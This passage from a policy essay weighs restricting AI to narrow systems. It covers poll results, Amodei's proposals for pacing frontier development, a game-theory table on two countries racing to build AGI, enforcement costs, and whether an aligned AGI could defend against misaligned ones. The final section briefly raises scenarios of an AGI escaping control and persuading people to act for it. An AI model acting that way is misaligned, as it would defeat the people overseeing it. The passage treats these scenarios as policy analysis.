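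An organisation that campaigns for restriction paid for this poll, and respondents read its descriptions of the technology before they answered. Still, the gap between 64% and 5% is too wide for wording alone to explain. A more serious weakness is that the main questions didn't mention any downside to waiting. Someone who wants to wait for proof of safety might answer differently if waiting delayed a cancer treatment or took away an assistant they used every day. Respondents also doubted that they would get what they wanted, and half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, according to the full analysis from the Future of Life Institute (2025).

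Industry leaders have supported slowing down, which is a different policy from staying narrow. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for a law that would require laboratories to assess risks, accept outside tests and have independent evaluators on site, and would let the government block dangerous training. He did not propose a general pause, but a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

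That wait would slow progress only moderately. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months, adding 90 days to each cycle would cut its pace by a third. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, so with the wait it would still progress about 27% faster than it used to. Amodei says that progress "will still seem fast".

Even this modest plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected to the September essay, asking why the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. This is a fair objection to voluntary pacing but a weaker one to a law that lets outsiders stop Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new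 essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed some of its training. Aguirre's much stricter plan would presumably meet far more resistance, despite the polls.

### Rivals who do not comply

Governments may fear that a rival will build AGI while they hold back. In December 2026 Amodei said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

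An invented example shows why verification matters so much. Two countries can each build AGI or hold back. The values are the same as at the start of this section. A country that builds alone has a 50% chance of aligning its AGI. If both race, haste cuts that chance to 40%, and each country is equally likely to win. If the AGI is aligned, the country that controls it gains 100 and the other loses 20. If it is misaligned, both lose 100. The table shows the expected value for one country.

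| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 40 | −60 |
| Country builds | 0 | −44 |

Each country does better by holding back if it is sure the other will too, but by racing if it expects the other to build. An agreement to hold back would therefore suit both countries, but it would collapse if they couldn't check on each other. It would also collapse if either government put the chance of alignment above 70%, because building alone would then look better to that government than mutual restraint.

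Aguirre argues that the US should pause first, press others to follow, and make clear that it may resume if they refuse. He thinks the US and China could each decide that superintelligence is against their own interests, because neither would control it. He points out that no military has built an army of genetically engineered soldiers, though it is probably possible. But he concedes that when major powers have given up a technology, they have mostly done so by choice, and that others have seldom managed to stop them from pursuing one.

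*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 essay, offers another reason for rivals to agree on a ban. Even an aligned AGI would spread its builder's values, so countries that didn't share them might attack the data centres. In the essay's thought experiment, a developer must explain the plan to every person on Earth before deploying the AGI, and each listener has a gun and permission to shoot. The essay suggests that the developer would be dead before reaching the hundredth person. The American poll suggests less hostility than that, since a third of people would accept superhuman AI if it were safe. But governments could be less hostile than the essay's listeners and still prefer that nobody has an AGI to the risk that an enemy has one.

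### Benefits forgone and powers of enforcement

*The costs of caution* argues that slowing AI down greatly delays cures. Amodei makes the same point from experience. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. One reader of *The costs of caution* replied that society already forgoes some benefits when the risks are high, as with research that makes viruses more dangerous, and that narrow AI could still help cure cancer. Aguirre similarly wants to give better tools to the millions of scientists the world already has.

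That reply is right about many cures but not about how soon they would arrive. In the example of a single drug, patients would get it in 2040 with narrow AI and in 2036 with an aligned AGI built in 2028. The restriction would delay the drug by four years, or longer if the narrow project chose the wrong protein. If nobody knew how to align an AGI in 2028, patients would not get the drug in 2036 even without the restriction.

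Aguirre acknowledges that enforcing his plan would provoke objections about privacy and surveillance, and that within a country it would look much like nationalising computing power. He replies that inspectors would see only how much computation a cluster performs, and that only a few companies would be affected. Both replies are reasonable for the first few years. As chips improve, however, the same limits would cover smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single graphics cards. A government would then have to monitor a large number of ordinary owners or accept that some of them could build what it had banned.

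### Aligned AGI as a defence

Some people think the world needs aligned general systems to stop misaligned ones. A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argued that making sure someone builds a good AGI is "much more robust" than trying to prevent everyone from building a bad one. A ban has to work everywhere, every year, and one with a 5% chance of failing each year would have only a 21% chance of lasting thirty years. People with only narrow tools and human coordinators might also react too slowly to an AGI that had escaped control.

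But a defender has to be aligned too. If developers could reliably build an aligned one, the main reason for the restriction would be gone, and if they couldn't, people might need protection from the defender itself. Aguirre would prefer to make the world harder to attack, for instance by using AI to rewrite important software so that its security can be proved. That would help against hacking but much less against an AGI that persuaded people to do things for it.

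The argument for building an aligned AGI as a defender becomes stronger as a restriction weakens. While a forbidden model costs a billion dollars and needs a large data centre, inspectors have a good chance of finding the project. Once it costs a couple of million, somebody will probably build one, and an aligned AGI may be the only adequate response. Alignment research therefore has to continue under a restriction to narrow AI, including work on systems capable enough to be worth studying, even though each one adds to the systems that someone could steal or misuse.
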